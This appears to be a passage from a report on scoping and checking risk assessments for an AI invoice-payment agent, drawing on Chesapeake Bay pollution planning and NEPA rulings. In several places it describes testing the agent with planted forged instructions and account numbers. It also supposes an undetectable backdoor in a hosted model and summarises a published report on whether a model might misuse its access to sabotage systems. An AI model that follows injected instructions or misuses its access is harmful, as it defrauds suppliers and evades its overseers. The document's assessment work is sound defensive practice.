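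Now suppose the vendor promises to halve the service's wrong payments to 1.5. The company could then allow 3.0 from emails, which would save staff time and delay fewer genuine requests. But if the promised cut doesn't happen, the total will be 8.5. The company will exceed its limit even though it followed its own plan, because its margin of 1 is smaller than the shortfall of 1.5. It could safely rely on at most 1.0 of the promised cut, and only if all its other estimates were right.

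The opposite mistake does less harm. If the company ignores the promise and the vendor keeps it, the total falls to 5.5 and the company will have spent more than necessary on checking emails. It can relax those checks once it has measured the improvement.

### How large a margin

The invoice company's margin is 12.5% of its limit, which is close to normal practice for water pollution limits, though that practice isn't a very good guide. *Margin of Safety in TMDLs* (2020), a review of plans approved between 2002 and 2016, found that the most common margin was 10% and that 84% of explicit margins weren't based on any method of estimating uncertainty. Slides hosted by EPA (2015) give a range from 5% to more than 40%.

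A company can instead work out what its margin would cover. Suppose each figure in the first plan has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 30%. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is:

0.3 × √(3.0² + 1.5² + 1.2² + 1.0² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.1

If the errors follow a bell curve, the true total would then have about an 82% chance of staying within the limit of 8. If the estimates were all wrong in the same direction, perhaps because the same optimistic person made them, the typical error would be 2.1 and the chance would fall to about 68%. A company that wanted to be 95% sure of staying within the limit would need a larger margin or better measurements.

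Planners can also build in a margin through cautious assumptions, which EPA calls an implicit margin. In the Chesapeake, EPA used an implicit margin for nitrogen and phosphorus and an explicit one for sediment. It expected the seawater entering the bay to become cleaner as Long Island Sound, the Delaware River and other places along the coast reduced their pollution from land. As one of its cautious assumptions, EPA left those cuts out of its model and counted only the effect of cleaner air, so the model probably overstated how much pollution the ocean would bring in.

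An implicit margin puts the caution where the uncertainty is, but its size is hard to state. EPA's *Guidelines for Reviewing TMDLs under Existing Regulations issued in 1992* (2002) therefore require planners to describe the cautious assumptions they rely on. Assessors should describe the less cautious ones too. For some parts of the bay, EPA's model kept showing about 1% of the water, measured over space and time, failing the oxygen standard even after large further cuts in nitrogen. EPA attributed this to a flaw in the modelling and counted the result as a pass. That judgement may well be right, but it makes the plan less cautious than a list of its conservative assumptions would suggest.

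A margin for uncertain estimates doesn't cover random variation from month to month. Even if the first plan works perfectly and the company averages exactly 7 wrong payments a month, about 27% of months would have 9 or more by chance, provided the mistakes are independent. The company has to decide whether 8 is a limit on the average or a ceiling for each month. To stay at or below 8 in 95% of months, it would have to bring the average down to about 4.7. EPA set annual limits for the Chesapeake because the bay responds mainly to the yearly total. It also calculated separate daily maximums, and expects the load to stay within them 95% of the time.

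### One breach that affects two sources

Adding the rows of the plan assumes that each source behaves independently of the others. A single breach could make that assumption badly wrong. If a firm hosts suppliers' email and also sells business records to the verification service, a thief who breaks into it can write from the suppliers' real addresses and change the records that the service uses to check those suppliers.

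The company still receives 20 forged emails a month, but the service approves the false accounts in them. The share that gets through rises from 7.5% to 80%, so wrong payments rise from 1.5 to 16 and the first plan's total rises from 7.0 to 21.5. Some of the 16 might already be counted in the service's own 3.0, but subtracting all 3.0 would still leave 18.5, more than twice the limit.

A long-run average can hide this danger. If such a breach affected one month in 20, the average would rise only to about 7.7, still within the limit. But if each month had an independent 5% chance of being affected, the company would have a 46% chance of at least one affected month in a year.

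Water standards limit brief extremes as well as averages. According to Linker and colleagues, summer oxygen levels in the bay's deep water must average at least 3 milligrams per litre over 30 days. They must also never fall below 1.7, because anchovy eggs and larvae may not survive even a brief shortage. The invoice company could similarly set one limit for its average and another for the worst month it will accept.

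### Scenarios, bounds and fault trees

An assessor can test a plan against a bad month by specifying that month's conditions and recalculating the total under them. In the earlier invoice example, even 1,000 correct checks couldn't rule out a fault rate at which the verification service would cause 9 wrong payments a month. With that figure, the total would be 13.0 under the first plan and 14.5 under the plan that relied on the vendor. Neither plan would meet the limit, so the company needs either a longer test of the service or a check after it.

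The assessor has to decide how severe a scenario the plan must survive. EPA tested the Chesapeake plan against years of high river flow, which wash more nitrogen into the bay. It first identified 1996–98 as the worst period, then found that flows like those occur only about once in 20 years. It used 1993–95 instead, because flows like those occur about once in 10 years, a standard more typical of such plans. An AI company should choose the scenario before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick the most severe one that its plan passes.

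A worst-case bound is the most harm that could occur, however unlikely. If the invoice company's sources produce 60 faults a month and each can cause only one wrong payment, the bound is 60. That is too high to be much use, but the company can lower it with a firm rule. For example, it could pay at most five invoices a month to changed bank accounts, one per account, before someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file. Forged emails could then cause at most five wrong payments, and the total in the breach would be 10.5 instead of 21.5, though some genuine suppliers would have to wait for a call.

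Bounds also help when nobody knows how often two checks fail together. If each misses 10% of forgeries, both could miss the same forgery anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. This bound holds only while each check keeps its usual miss rate, so it wouldn't cover a breach that disabled one of them.

A fault tree shows which combinations of failures lead to the harm. The assessor writes the harm at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath. If a harm requires two failures at once, an "and" joins them, and the assessor multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If either failure is enough, an "or" joins them, and the probability of at least one is:

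1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

where p and q are the probabilities of the two failures. For example, a forged email might lead to a wrong payment only if the company's other checks miss it (80%) and the verification service doesn't stop it (9.4%), which multiplies to 7.5%. The assessor then looks for any event that could cause both failures or disable one of the checks. The breach belongs on its own branch, where the service stops nothing and the share that gets through is 80%.

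The tree is most useful for finding such shared causes, even when the probabilities are guesses. It works less well for agents that copy one another, because a tree cannot represent influence that runs in loops. An assessor would do better to simulate those agents. A tree also leaves out any failure that nobody thought to include.

### Harms with no common unit

A total also needs a common unit. EPA doesn't add pounds of nitrogen to pounds of sediment. The Chesapeake plan consists of 276 limits, one for each of three pollutants in each of 92 parts of the bay. However, Linker and colleagues explain that the plan allows some exchange between cuts in nitrogen and cuts in phosphorus. This is possible because planners can compare the two pollutants by how much they lower the oxygen in the water.

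The invoice company can compare wrong payments with late ones because both cost money, but it has no such scale for comparing a wrong payment with a leak of a supplier's bank details and home address. Suppose one design causes 6 wrong payments and 2 leaks a month, while another causes 3 wrong payments and 4 leaks. If a leak counts the same as a wrong payment, the second design has the lower total, 7 against 8, but if a leak counts three times as much, the first does, 12 against 15. Someone who sees only the combined score can't tell which weight was chosen.

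It is usually better to set a separate limit for each harm and require a design to meet them all. If several designs do, someone with the authority to choose should pick one and give reasons.

Under a limit on the number of wrong payments, a $2 million mistake counts the same as a $500 one, so the company may also want a limit on the amount lost. It could set a separate limit for small suppliers, since a missing payment that a large firm would hardly notice might put a small one out of business. The Chesapeake plan similarly sets limits for each part of the bay, so clean water in one place can't make up for foul water in another.

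## Deciding where to stop and writing the scope statement

Even with a separate limit for each harm, the invoice company can't trace everything that contributes to that harm. The verification service may buy data from other firms, which have their own suppliers, so the assessor has to decide how far back to go and justify the decision. US courts have long disagreed about similar decisions under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major projects. In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies much more freedom to limit how far they trace those effects.

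### A railway without its oil wells

Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County concerned a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah. The line would connect the Uinta Basin, which produces waxy crude oil, to the national rail network so that trains could carry the oil to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves railway lines, gave permission in 2021. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Board's environmental study ran to 637 pages, with 3,000 more in appendices. But it didn't examine in detail the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

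Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court agreed with them in 2023. The court concluded that the Board had to consider the wells and refineries even though it couldn't control them directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the court reasoned that the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production and that the Board could refuse permission if the environmental harm outweighed the benefits.

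The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not taking part. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, argued that an agency is better placed than a court to judge how far its own study should go. He also treated the drilling and refining as separate projects, which other people would start and other agencies would regulate. Even if those projects were foreseeable and wouldn't happen without the railway, the law didn't make the Board responsible for their effects. The Board could therefore draw a "manageable line" around the railway. Kavanaugh blamed overly intrusive court review for years of delay and for making railways, wind turbines and housing scarcer and more expensive.

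Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result for a narrower reason. The law didn't allow the Board to reject a railway because of the goods it would carry. Nothing the Board learned about oil refineries could have changed its decision, so it didn't have to study them.

These two lines of reasoning would sometimes produce different scopes. Suppose an agency may lawfully refuse a project because of pollution from a separate factory that it doesn't regulate. Kavanaugh's reasoning would probably let the agency leave the factory out, while Sotomayor's would probably require the agency to consider it. Both let an agency study more than the law requires.

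### Cumulative review after the ruling

The ruling didn't directly settle what happens to cumulative review. For most of the period since 1978, federal regulations required agencies to add a project's effects to those of other activities, whoever was responsible for them. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, argues that the Court now asks whether the agency regulates the source of an effect instead of whether the effect is foreseeable. His example is the Keystone XL oil pipeline, for which a 2014 study estimated that crude from tar sands produces about 17% more greenhouse gas per barrel over its life cycle than average US crude. Under the new ruling, that analysis would have been optional.

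The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) also withdrew the government-wide regulations in April 2025, after President Trump revoked the executive order that had authorised them. CEQ (2026) confirmed the withdrawal in a final rule in January 2026, leaving each agency with its own procedures. The Interior Department then dropped its requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

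Cumulative review still has some legal force, but much less than before. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) found that agencies won over 80% of the cases it examined that applied the ruling. In one case described in Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026), an appeals court allowed the Forest Service to assess a mine without assessing a separate housing development. Agencies can still lose if they ignore an obviously adjacent project or skip cumulative analysis altogether. But most of these cases concern reviews done under the old regulations, and WilmerHale expects the risk of losing to fall as courts turn to newer reviews.

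Much of the case for a narrow scope applies to AI assessments. An assessment has to finish to protect anyone, and the people who run a service usually understand it better than their customers do. But the argument is most reassuring when someone else examines what the assessor leaves out. Other agencies regulate oil wells and refineries, but often no one has a similar duty to examine the connection between one company's AI agent and another's.

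### Dirtier water at the borders

Data on water pollution can help show what happens when each authority looks after its own area. In *Relationships between borders, management agencies, and the likelihood of watershed impairment*, Epperly, Witt and colleagues (2018) checked which of 60,726 small US watersheds contained water that a state had listed as failing its quality standards. They found such water in 35.8% of the watersheds that crossed a state or national border or lay on a coast, compared with 27.0% of the rest.

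To test whether chance could explain the gap, the team drew a random half of each group 1,000 times and compared the results with the national share. It also checked two other explanations. Watersheds with more farms and towns were more likely to fail, as were those with more land upstream, but neither factor differed significantly between the two groups.

Among watersheds with some public land, those with more state agencies tended to have dirtier water, especially at borders and coasts, while those with more federal agencies tended to have cleaner water. Epperly and colleagues suggest that agencies may each leave the problem to the others, or may fail to agree on what to do. States may also care less about pollution that flows away from them. But dirty water could instead attract more agencies. The study covers a single year, states report pollution differently, and it includes coasts,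 so it isn't purely a study of political borders.

Meng (2022), in *Beggar-thy-Neighbor or Free-riding?*, looks more directly at the cause by studying what states did about pollution from farms and other diffuse sources. States were about 46% less likely to have assessed the water in areas on their borders. Since Epperly and colleagues counted only water that states had listed, missing assessments may have led them to underestimate the gap.

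Meng also found that rivers within 5 kilometres upstream of a state border were 10 to 19% less likely to get a pollution limit than rivers that stayed inside one state, and rivers within 10 kilometres downstream were 26 to 56% less likely. Meng interprets the upstream gap as states letting pollution flow to their neighbours, and the downstream gap as states waiting for their neighbours to clean it up. The downstream gap was larger when the upstream state had a good environmental record. By contrast, federal grants, which need EPA's approval, favoured border areas.

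A company that buys a service from a well-regarded AI provider may be tempted to wait in the same way. The provider may assume that customers test its model in their own systems, so neither tests the connection. These studies can't show how often this happens with AI, but they are a good reason not to leave things out of scope based on ownership alone.

### Three questions about an influence

The Supreme Court was deciding what the law could require of the Board, while Epperly and colleagues were studying where water is dirty. People arguing about scope often treat such questions as one. An assessor should ask separately whether something affects the harm, whether the assessor can change anything about it, and whether the assessor is responsible for it. The table applies these questions to the invoice company, using illustrative figures from before the company tightened its checks.

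| Influence | Does it affect wrong payments? | What can the company change? | What is the company answerable for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification service | Yes, 3.0 a month | Not the service's methods, but it can add a check or switch vendor | It will usually still owe the supplier, whoever made the mistake |
| Forged emails | Yes, 4.0 a month | Not how many arrive, but how many succeed | The same debt to the supplier |
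| Software that formats monthly reports | No | Almost everything | The accuracy of its reports |
| Strangers the agent might email | No | Which addresses the agent can write to | Possibly any harm the messages cause |

The first column should determine what goes on the map. What the company can change determines where it focuses its effort, and the scope must include at least everything it is answerable for. Lack of control is therefore a poor reason to exclude the verification service. The Board had to accept whatever lawful freight the railway would carry, but a company can add checks, change suppliers or decide not to use an agent at all, so even Sotomayor's test would give it a fairly wide scope.

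A company's accountability for a harm can also change while the harm stays the same. Chagnon, Flynn and colleagues (2026) summarise a November 2026 appeals ruling on California's climate-disclosure laws. For now, the state can require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but not from their wider value chains. The court based the distinction on free speech, and the ruling doesn't change how much a supplier's emissions warm the planet.

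### How AI rules divide the work

The EU's AI Act gives model providers and system providers separate duties. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document them and explain their capabilities and limits to the businesses that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) must also assess and reduce EU-wide risks.

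A company that provides a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must consider both the system's intended use and its foreseeable misuse. But Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. The legal scope therefore depends partly on what the provider can change, much as in Sotomayor's opinion, and the risks left out may still be large.

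Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information and technical access they will give, with an exception for some free and open-source tools. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, can take on the provider's duties. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The invoice agent probably isn't on the high-risk list, so the company would have to get most of this supplier information through its contracts.

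The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more than the model itself. Under its safety and security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk should also consider the systems and other software into which someone might foreseeably build the model. The chapter also mentions access to tools, human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains that signatories must assign responsibility for checking that their risk management works and report the results to the board or its equivalent.

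The same paper compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of company governance. It rates model audits as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because new ways of attacking a model keep appearing. It rates governance audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting. These ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest the narrowest scope isn't necessarily the cheapest over time.

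The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, treats risks from third parties as part of an organisation's own risk. It recommends that organisations map the risks of outside software and data, monitor them regularly, and plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems. It also warns that a developer and its customer may measure risk differently, but it doesn't specify which of them must test a connection.

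State laws concentrate on the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from using models inside the company. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't contribute materially. This limit on a developer's liability is reasonable, but someone still has to examine the combination to find out what contributed.

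From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three state laws would make the invoice company assess its own agent. The company could use the reports they require to learn more about its model provider, but not to find out how often a forged email succeeds against its agent.

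### What two published reports cover

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), for example, assesses whether the model might misuse its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions. It covers work at Anthropic, at other AI developers and in governments, so its scope extends beyond what Anthropic owns. It excludes deliberate misuse of the model by people, which is a separate threat.

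Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible". Part of its argument is that the model has no consistent dangerous goals, which it inferred from tests and can't observe directly. Anthropic can examine its own monitoring, but for other organisations it relies much more on assumptions about how they supervise the model. Readers at those organisations could check the assumptions that apply there.

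OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, from the same month, covers a model that writes and runs code. The card states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's "High" threshold for cyber capability. Because OpenAI couldn't rule this out, it cautiously assumed the model had reached the threshold and applied the stronger safeguards.

The card also describes parts of the surrounding system, including an isolated environment for running code and limits on internet access. Customers can loosen those limits, and the risk then depends partly on which sites they allow. OpenAI can't test every such choice in advance. The catastrophic risks its safety framework tracks are biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, so even a perfect report would not cover a false bank account. The invoice company could use either report as evidence about a model, but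 it would still need its own assessment.

### When another influence no longer matters

A practical rule is to stop when no further influence could change the decision. For a limit such as the invoice company's, the assessor can write:

highest plausible total = total so far + the most that the omitted influences could add

If the highest plausible total is within the limit, the assessor can stop and approve the system. The assessor can also stop if the total so far is clearly over the limit, because adding more sources of harm won't bring it back under. A failing system therefore often needs less assessment than a passing one. Before the invoice company tightened its checks, it made 10 wrong payments a month against a limit of 8. If it trusted that figure, it didn't need to trace the verification service's data suppliers to know that it had to act.

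The plan that takes the verification service as it is lowers the total to 7.0, so the omitted influences now matter more. Suppose staff change the bank details of 20 suppliers a month after phone calls, and up to one in ten of those calls could come from a fraudster. That could add 2 wrong payments and raise the total to 9.0, so the company can't ignore the calls. Barring staff from changing the record by hand would prevent these payments and return the total to 7.0. That leaves a safety margin of 1.0, and the company should use as little of it as possible on omissions.

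The rule has to apply to all the omissions together. Ten influences that each cause 0.2 wrong payments a month would look harmless separately, but together they would add 2.0 and exceed the limit.

Cost matters as well. The most that it is worth spending on an investigation is roughly:

value of investigating = chance that it changes the decision × what the better decision would save

If tracing a data supplier has a 5% chance of leading the company to choose a different service, and switching would save $40,000, the tracing is worth at most about $2,000. Losses to other people belong in the calculation too. Otherwise, the company could save money by leaving out the harms that others bear.

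A weakness of the rule is that it depends on an estimate of the influence being left out, and that estimate can be wrong. A Chesapeake planner who applied it in 1987 might well have guessed that the air contributed little nitrogen and left out one of the bay's main sources of it. The rule also can't be applied to an influence that nobody has thought of.

The assessor can partly address this by using the highest figure the evidence allows instead of a best guess, and by taking a quick measurement before excluding anything large or unfamiliar. Some exclusions don't need an estimate of frequency. If the report-formatting software can't write to the supplier record or reach the payment step, it can't cause a wrong payment however often it fails, but the assessor has to test that it lacks this access.

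The rule is also easy to abuse. If managers have already decided to launch, no finding can change the decision, so they could claim there was nothing to assess. Before the assessment begins, the company should therefore write down its options and the result that would lead it to choose each one. Someone who doesn't gain from an early launch should set the estimates for whatever the assessment omits.

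### A scope statement for the invoice agent

A scope statement is the written record of these choices. It should be short enough that the decision-maker will read it. The invoice company could begin its statement with the terms of the assessment. All figures are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Let the agent keep paying invoices, or hold its payments until a person approves them |
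| Endpoint | Money paid to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier owed |
| Limit | An average of 8 wrong payments a month among 10,000 invoices |
| Period | One month's payments, followed for another 60 days so that suppliers have time to complain |
| System | The model version, prompts, tools and permissions recorded on the assessment date |
| Other harms | Late payments, leaked bank details and harm to people the agent contacts, each with a separate assessment |
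| Person responsible | The finance director, by name |

The rest of the page gives each influence one of four marks. "Examined" means the assessor looked inside it, while "tested at the boundary" means the assessor measured only what crossed into the company's system. "Assumed" means the conclusion depends on something the assessor hasn't tested. "Excluded" means the assessor left the influence out because it has no significant effect on this endpoint.

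| Influence | Mark | Evidence or reason | Wrong payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, supplier record, payment step and staff checks | Examined | Assessor read the settings and tried forbidden changes | Counted in the rows below |
| Phone calls to staff | Examined | Staff can no longer change bank details by hand | 0 |
| Supplier emails | Tested at the boundary | 7.5% of planted forgeries got through | 1.5 |
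| Verification service | Tested at the boundary | Assessor sent false pairs of suppliers and accounts, but the test was too small to rule out 9 | 3.0 |
| Suppliers' own agents | Tested at the boundary | Assessor planted false account numbers in messages | 1.2 |
| Hosted model's ordinary errors | Tested at the boundary | Assessor ran saved invoices and requests | 1.0 |
| Web lookups | Tested at the boundary | Checks caught 98% of planted faults | 0.3 |
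| Backdoor in the hosted model | Assumed absent | No available test could rule it out | 0 |
| Breach affecting both suppliers' email and the verification service | Assumed absent in a normal month | The cap on payments to changed accounts would hold that month's total to 10.5 | 0 |
| Suppliers' complaints | Assumed to arrive within 60 days | Past complaints did | No separate figure |
| Outage of the hosted model | Excluded | Payments stop, and no backup model takes over | 0 |
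| Report-formatting software | Excluded | Tests confirmed that it can't change the record or make a payment | 0 |
| Total | | | 7.0 |

The total is within the limit, but the test of the verification service was too small to justify unconditional approval. The finance director could pay for a longer test, add a check after the service, or hold payments to changed accounts in the meantime. If the statement had given only the total, the director would not have known to consider these options.

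### Signs of a bad scope statement

A reviewer can learn a lot from which items the scope statement marks as examined, assumed or excluded, even before checking any evidence. If the company has examined everything it owns and excluded everything else, it has probably drawn the boundary by ownership. A statement with no assumptions is almost certainly incomplete, because no company can fully inspect a hosted model. The reviewer should also ask what the company did to examine each item, since reading a vendor's brochure isn't enough.

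The reviewer should read the reasons for exclusions most closely. "Outside our control" is a weak reason, because something the organisation doesn't control can still affect the harm. "Low risk" is nearly as weak without a figure or an explanation of why there is no route to the harm. The reviewer should also add up the largest plausible effects of everything marked assumed or excluded, and compare the total with the room left under the limit. If every uncertain figure favours approval, someone may have chosen the figures to get that result.

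WilmerHale describes two cases that the Forest Service lost after Seven County, which show other faults to look for. In one, a court rejected project maps and a management plan because they were too vague for the public to comment on properly. An AI scope statement that names "the latest model" and "standard tools" is also too vague, because nobody could later tell what the assessor tested. In the other, the agency had defined its project's purpose so narrowly that it ruled out reasonable alternatives in advance. The invoice company would make a similar mistake if it set out to assess only whether the agent copies account numbers correctly.

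Some faults appear only when the reviewer compares statements from connected companies. For example, the invoice company may have marked the verification service's data as "assumed, tested by vendor", while the vendor states that customers are responsible for checking results before they pay. The reviewer should ask both companies for the test results, and if neither has any, the connection is untested.

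## Checking the assumptions and reopening the assessment

Any of the assumptions in the invoice company's scope statement could stop being true after the finance director approves the statement. The 2010 Chesapeake plan depended on a similar assumption about a dam. That assumption was wrong, and the states are still working out how to make up for it.

### The reservoir behind Conowingo Dam

The Susquehanna River slows down behind Conowingo Dam in Maryland, so mud and sand sink to the bottom and take phosphorus with them. Hirsch (2012), in *Flux of Nitrogen, Phosphorus, and Suspended Sediment from the Susquehanna River Basin*, reports that in the mid-1990s the dam's reservoir and two others just upstream kept about 70% of the river's sediment and 40% of its phosphorus out of Chesapeake Bay. They stopped only about 2% of the nitrogen, because sediment carries little of it.

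The dam generates electricity, and the cleaner water was a side effect, but it made the states' task easier. EPA (2022) acknowledged that the plan would have required larger cuts from the states if the reservoir had filled before 2010.

The planners knew that the reservoir was filling. EPA's *Sediments behind the Susquehanna Dams Technical Documentation*, an appendix to the plan, estimated that the reservoir had room for another 30 million tons of sediment and gained about 2 million tons a year. It would fill in 15 to 20 years, or perhaps 25 to 30 if less sediment arrived and floods washed some out. The plan ran to 2025, 15 years away, so EPA assumed that the reservoir would keep trapping sediment at its current rate until then.

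This left no room for error at the short end of the forecast. It also assumed that the reservoir would trap sediment at a constant rate until it was full. Even a perfect forecast of the date would not have justified that assumption because, as Hirsch explains, less sediment settles as a reservoir fills and floods scour more from the bottom, until the two balance on average.

Under a clause in the appendix, EPA "would consider adjusting" the interim targets for Pennsylvania, Maryland and New York if monitoring showed that the dam was trapping less. The clause did not specify how large the decline had to be or who would pay for the extra cuts.

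### The samples that revealed the error

Hirsch analysed water samples taken at the dam since 1978, including some from the flood that followed Tropical Storm Lee in September 2011. After adjusting for wet and dry years, he found that between 1996 and 2011 the phosphorus passing the dam rose by 55% and the sediment by 97%, even though less of both was coming from upstream. Nitrogen fell by 3.2%.

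Most of the evidence came from a few days of very high water. At low flows, concentrations of phosphorus and sediment were the same as in earlier decades or slightly lower, so someone who sampled only on ordinary days might have concluded that the river was improving. The Lee flood supplied 1.8% of the river's water over ten years but 22% of its phosphorus and 39% of its sediment. The river had no extreme floods between 1997 and 2003, so there was little chance to notice the change.

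An early warning came in 2004, when a sample contained about three times as much phosphorus as any from the previous 26 years. Hirsch and others left it out of a 2010 analysis because it looked suspect, but four more high readings in 2011 made it credible. Restoring that sample and adding three more years of data raised the estimated increase in yearly phosphorus between 2000 and 2008 from 390 tons to 740. Excluding a single strange reading was reasonable, but nobody could check the reading without another large flood.

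The assumption was probably wrong from the start. According to *Nutrient Flux and Sediment Transport Modeling Results*, a study of whether to dredge the reservoir, the amounts of material entering and leaving it came into balance around the late 1990s. Linker, Batiuk and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of Reservoir Infill on Coastal Deep Water Hypoxia*, modelled how the extra phosphorus and sediment would affect the bay. In the worst-affected area, the share of deep water failing the oxygen standard, measured over space and time, rose by 3 percentage points.

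### Who was left to pay

The figures finally changed in 2017, at a review the plan had scheduled. Modellers compared the reservoir as it was in 1995 with the fuller reservoir of 2010 and concluded that the states would have to cut another 6 million pounds of nitrogen and 0.26 million pounds of phosphorus a year. In the models, the fuller reservoir released 13 million more pounds of nitrogen, but the review counted only the part likely to affect water quality. Hirsch's measurements showed a slight fall in nitrogen, which included the effect of cuts upstream, so the nitrogen figure depends heavily on the models.

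The six states and the District of Columbia agreed to write a separate clean-up plan and pool their money. They finished the plan in July 2021, but nobody had committed any money to it. Farms would make 89% of the nitrogen cut through measures such as planting trees along streams. EPA responded that it had "no confidence" in the cuts and threatened to divide the cuts among the states if nothing changed within 60 days.

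In July 2022 the partners agreed on a slower approach, with only Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland doing the work. Pennsylvania is responsible for 6.41 million of the 6.67 million pounds of nitrogen in the plan, although the dam is in Maryland (EPA, 2023). The three states were to make a quarter of the total cut by the end of 2025. According to EPA's *Evaluation of the Conowingo WIP Steering Committee’s 2026-2027 Milestone Commitments* (2026), their draft commitments for 2026 and 2027 would remove 245,300 pounds of nitrogen a year. That is 14.6% of the cut due by the end of 2025 and less than 4% of the total.

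The dam's owner, Constellation Energy, will also pay for some work. Its responsibility had been disputed for years, and a 2022 court ruling cancelled the dam's 50-year licence (Insurance Journal, 2025). Constellation and Maryland reached a $340 million settlement in October 2025. Constellation's law firm, Jenner & Block, values the part for water quality and resilience at $87.6 million. Condon (2026), in *Conowingo Dam appeal dropped, allowing $340M settlement to go forward*, reports that a group of Maryland counties dropped its challenge to the deal in January 2026.

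Five years passed between Hirsch's evidence and the new figures, and another four before there was a plan. The measurement was good enough, but the planners had not agreed beforehand how to act on it.

### The bay's results to 2025

In August 2026 the Chesapeake Bay Program published its estimates for 2025, the deadline in the original plan.

| Pollutant | Load in 2009 (pounds) | Load in 2025 (pounds) | Goal (pounds) | Share of the planned cut achieved |
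|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sediment | 18.8 billion | 17.6 billion | 18.6 billion | 100% |
| Phosphorus | 16.8 million | 13.2 million | 12.8 million | 90% |
| Nitrogen | 297.1 million | 252.7 million | 219.5 million | 57% |

The program has changed its models and targets since 2010, so these goals don't match the limits in the original plan. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reported slightly better estimates for 2024, of 92% for phosphorus and 59% for nitrogen. Under an agreement revised in 2025, the states will keep working towards the present targets until 2030, and will then have new targets to meet by 2040.

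The dam explains little of the nitrogen shortfall of 33.2 million pounds. EPA treats the dam's 6 million pounds as a cut on top of the 2025 goal and assesses it separately. Even if those 6 million pounds were part of the shortfall, they would account for only 18% of it. The dam may have had an indirect effect, since EPA warned that the dam's clean-up plan could compete with the states' other plans for money and staff.

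All these percentages come from models that estimate what clean-up measures should achieve. Mayo (2026), in *Chesapeake Bay Foundation Statement on Bay Cleanup Progress*, calls for more monitoring of the water itself, because the modelled cuts are only part of the evidence. That seems right, given how the error at Conowingo was discovered.

### Safeguards that someone else runs

An AI assessor often relies on something like the reservoir, such as a model provider that filters out hidden instructions before they reach the model, or a vendor that checks bank details. The assessor measures how much harm gets through while these safeguards are working, and can mistake the result for a property of their own system. Some of the protection may be accidental. For example, the invoice company's email host may block most forged invoices as spam, so only 20 a month reach the agent. If the host changed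 its spam filter, the agent could face several times as many.

Software can change much faster than a reservoir. Conowingo's reservoir took most of a century to fill with sediment, while the update that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was active for only 16 hours. A yearly review would have been frequent enough for the dam, but it could miss a faulty software filter.

Unlike sediment, attackers also adapt. A fraudster whose emails fail can try new wording until something works, then send it to every company that uses the same filter. A test made of last year's forgeries might therefore show steady results while real losses rise. The company should keep some test cases the same, so that it can compare results from month to month, and replace others with copies of the latest real attempts.

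The AI assessor's job is easier in two ways. Hirsch had to wait years for a flood, but a company can send itself a large number of forged invoices whenever it likes. Repairs can also be quicker. A provider may be able to restore a filter within hours, while according to EPA's appendix, dredging just enough to keep up with new sediment would cost about $48 million a year.

### Auditing a system after release

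*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should keep checking AI systems for as long as they are in use. It treats this as a statistical problem. The auditor states a limit that the system must stay within, estimates the risk that the system is exceeding it, and steps in when that risk becomes too high.

How much an auditor can check depends on access. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model and its training, while black-box access allows only sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access is in between, and may include documents or controlled tests. Vadlamani and colleagues describe who usually has each kind of access.

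| Auditor | Usual access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own teams | White-box | Examine training data and run internal safety tests |
| Trusted outside auditors | Grey-box | Review documents and test under controlled conditions |
| Regulators | Grey-box or white-box | Check compliance and read system records or logs |
| Outside researchers and civil society groups | Black-box | Send inputs and look for biased or unsafe outputs |
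| Users | Black-box | Report failures they meet in everyday use |

The invoice company has full access to its own prompts and payment step but only black-box access to the hosted model and the verification service. It can find out whether more forgeries are getting through with this access, but it may not be able to find out why, since the cause could be a new filter at the provider or a cleverer fraudster. The company would need the provider to tell it what had changed and when to identify the cause.

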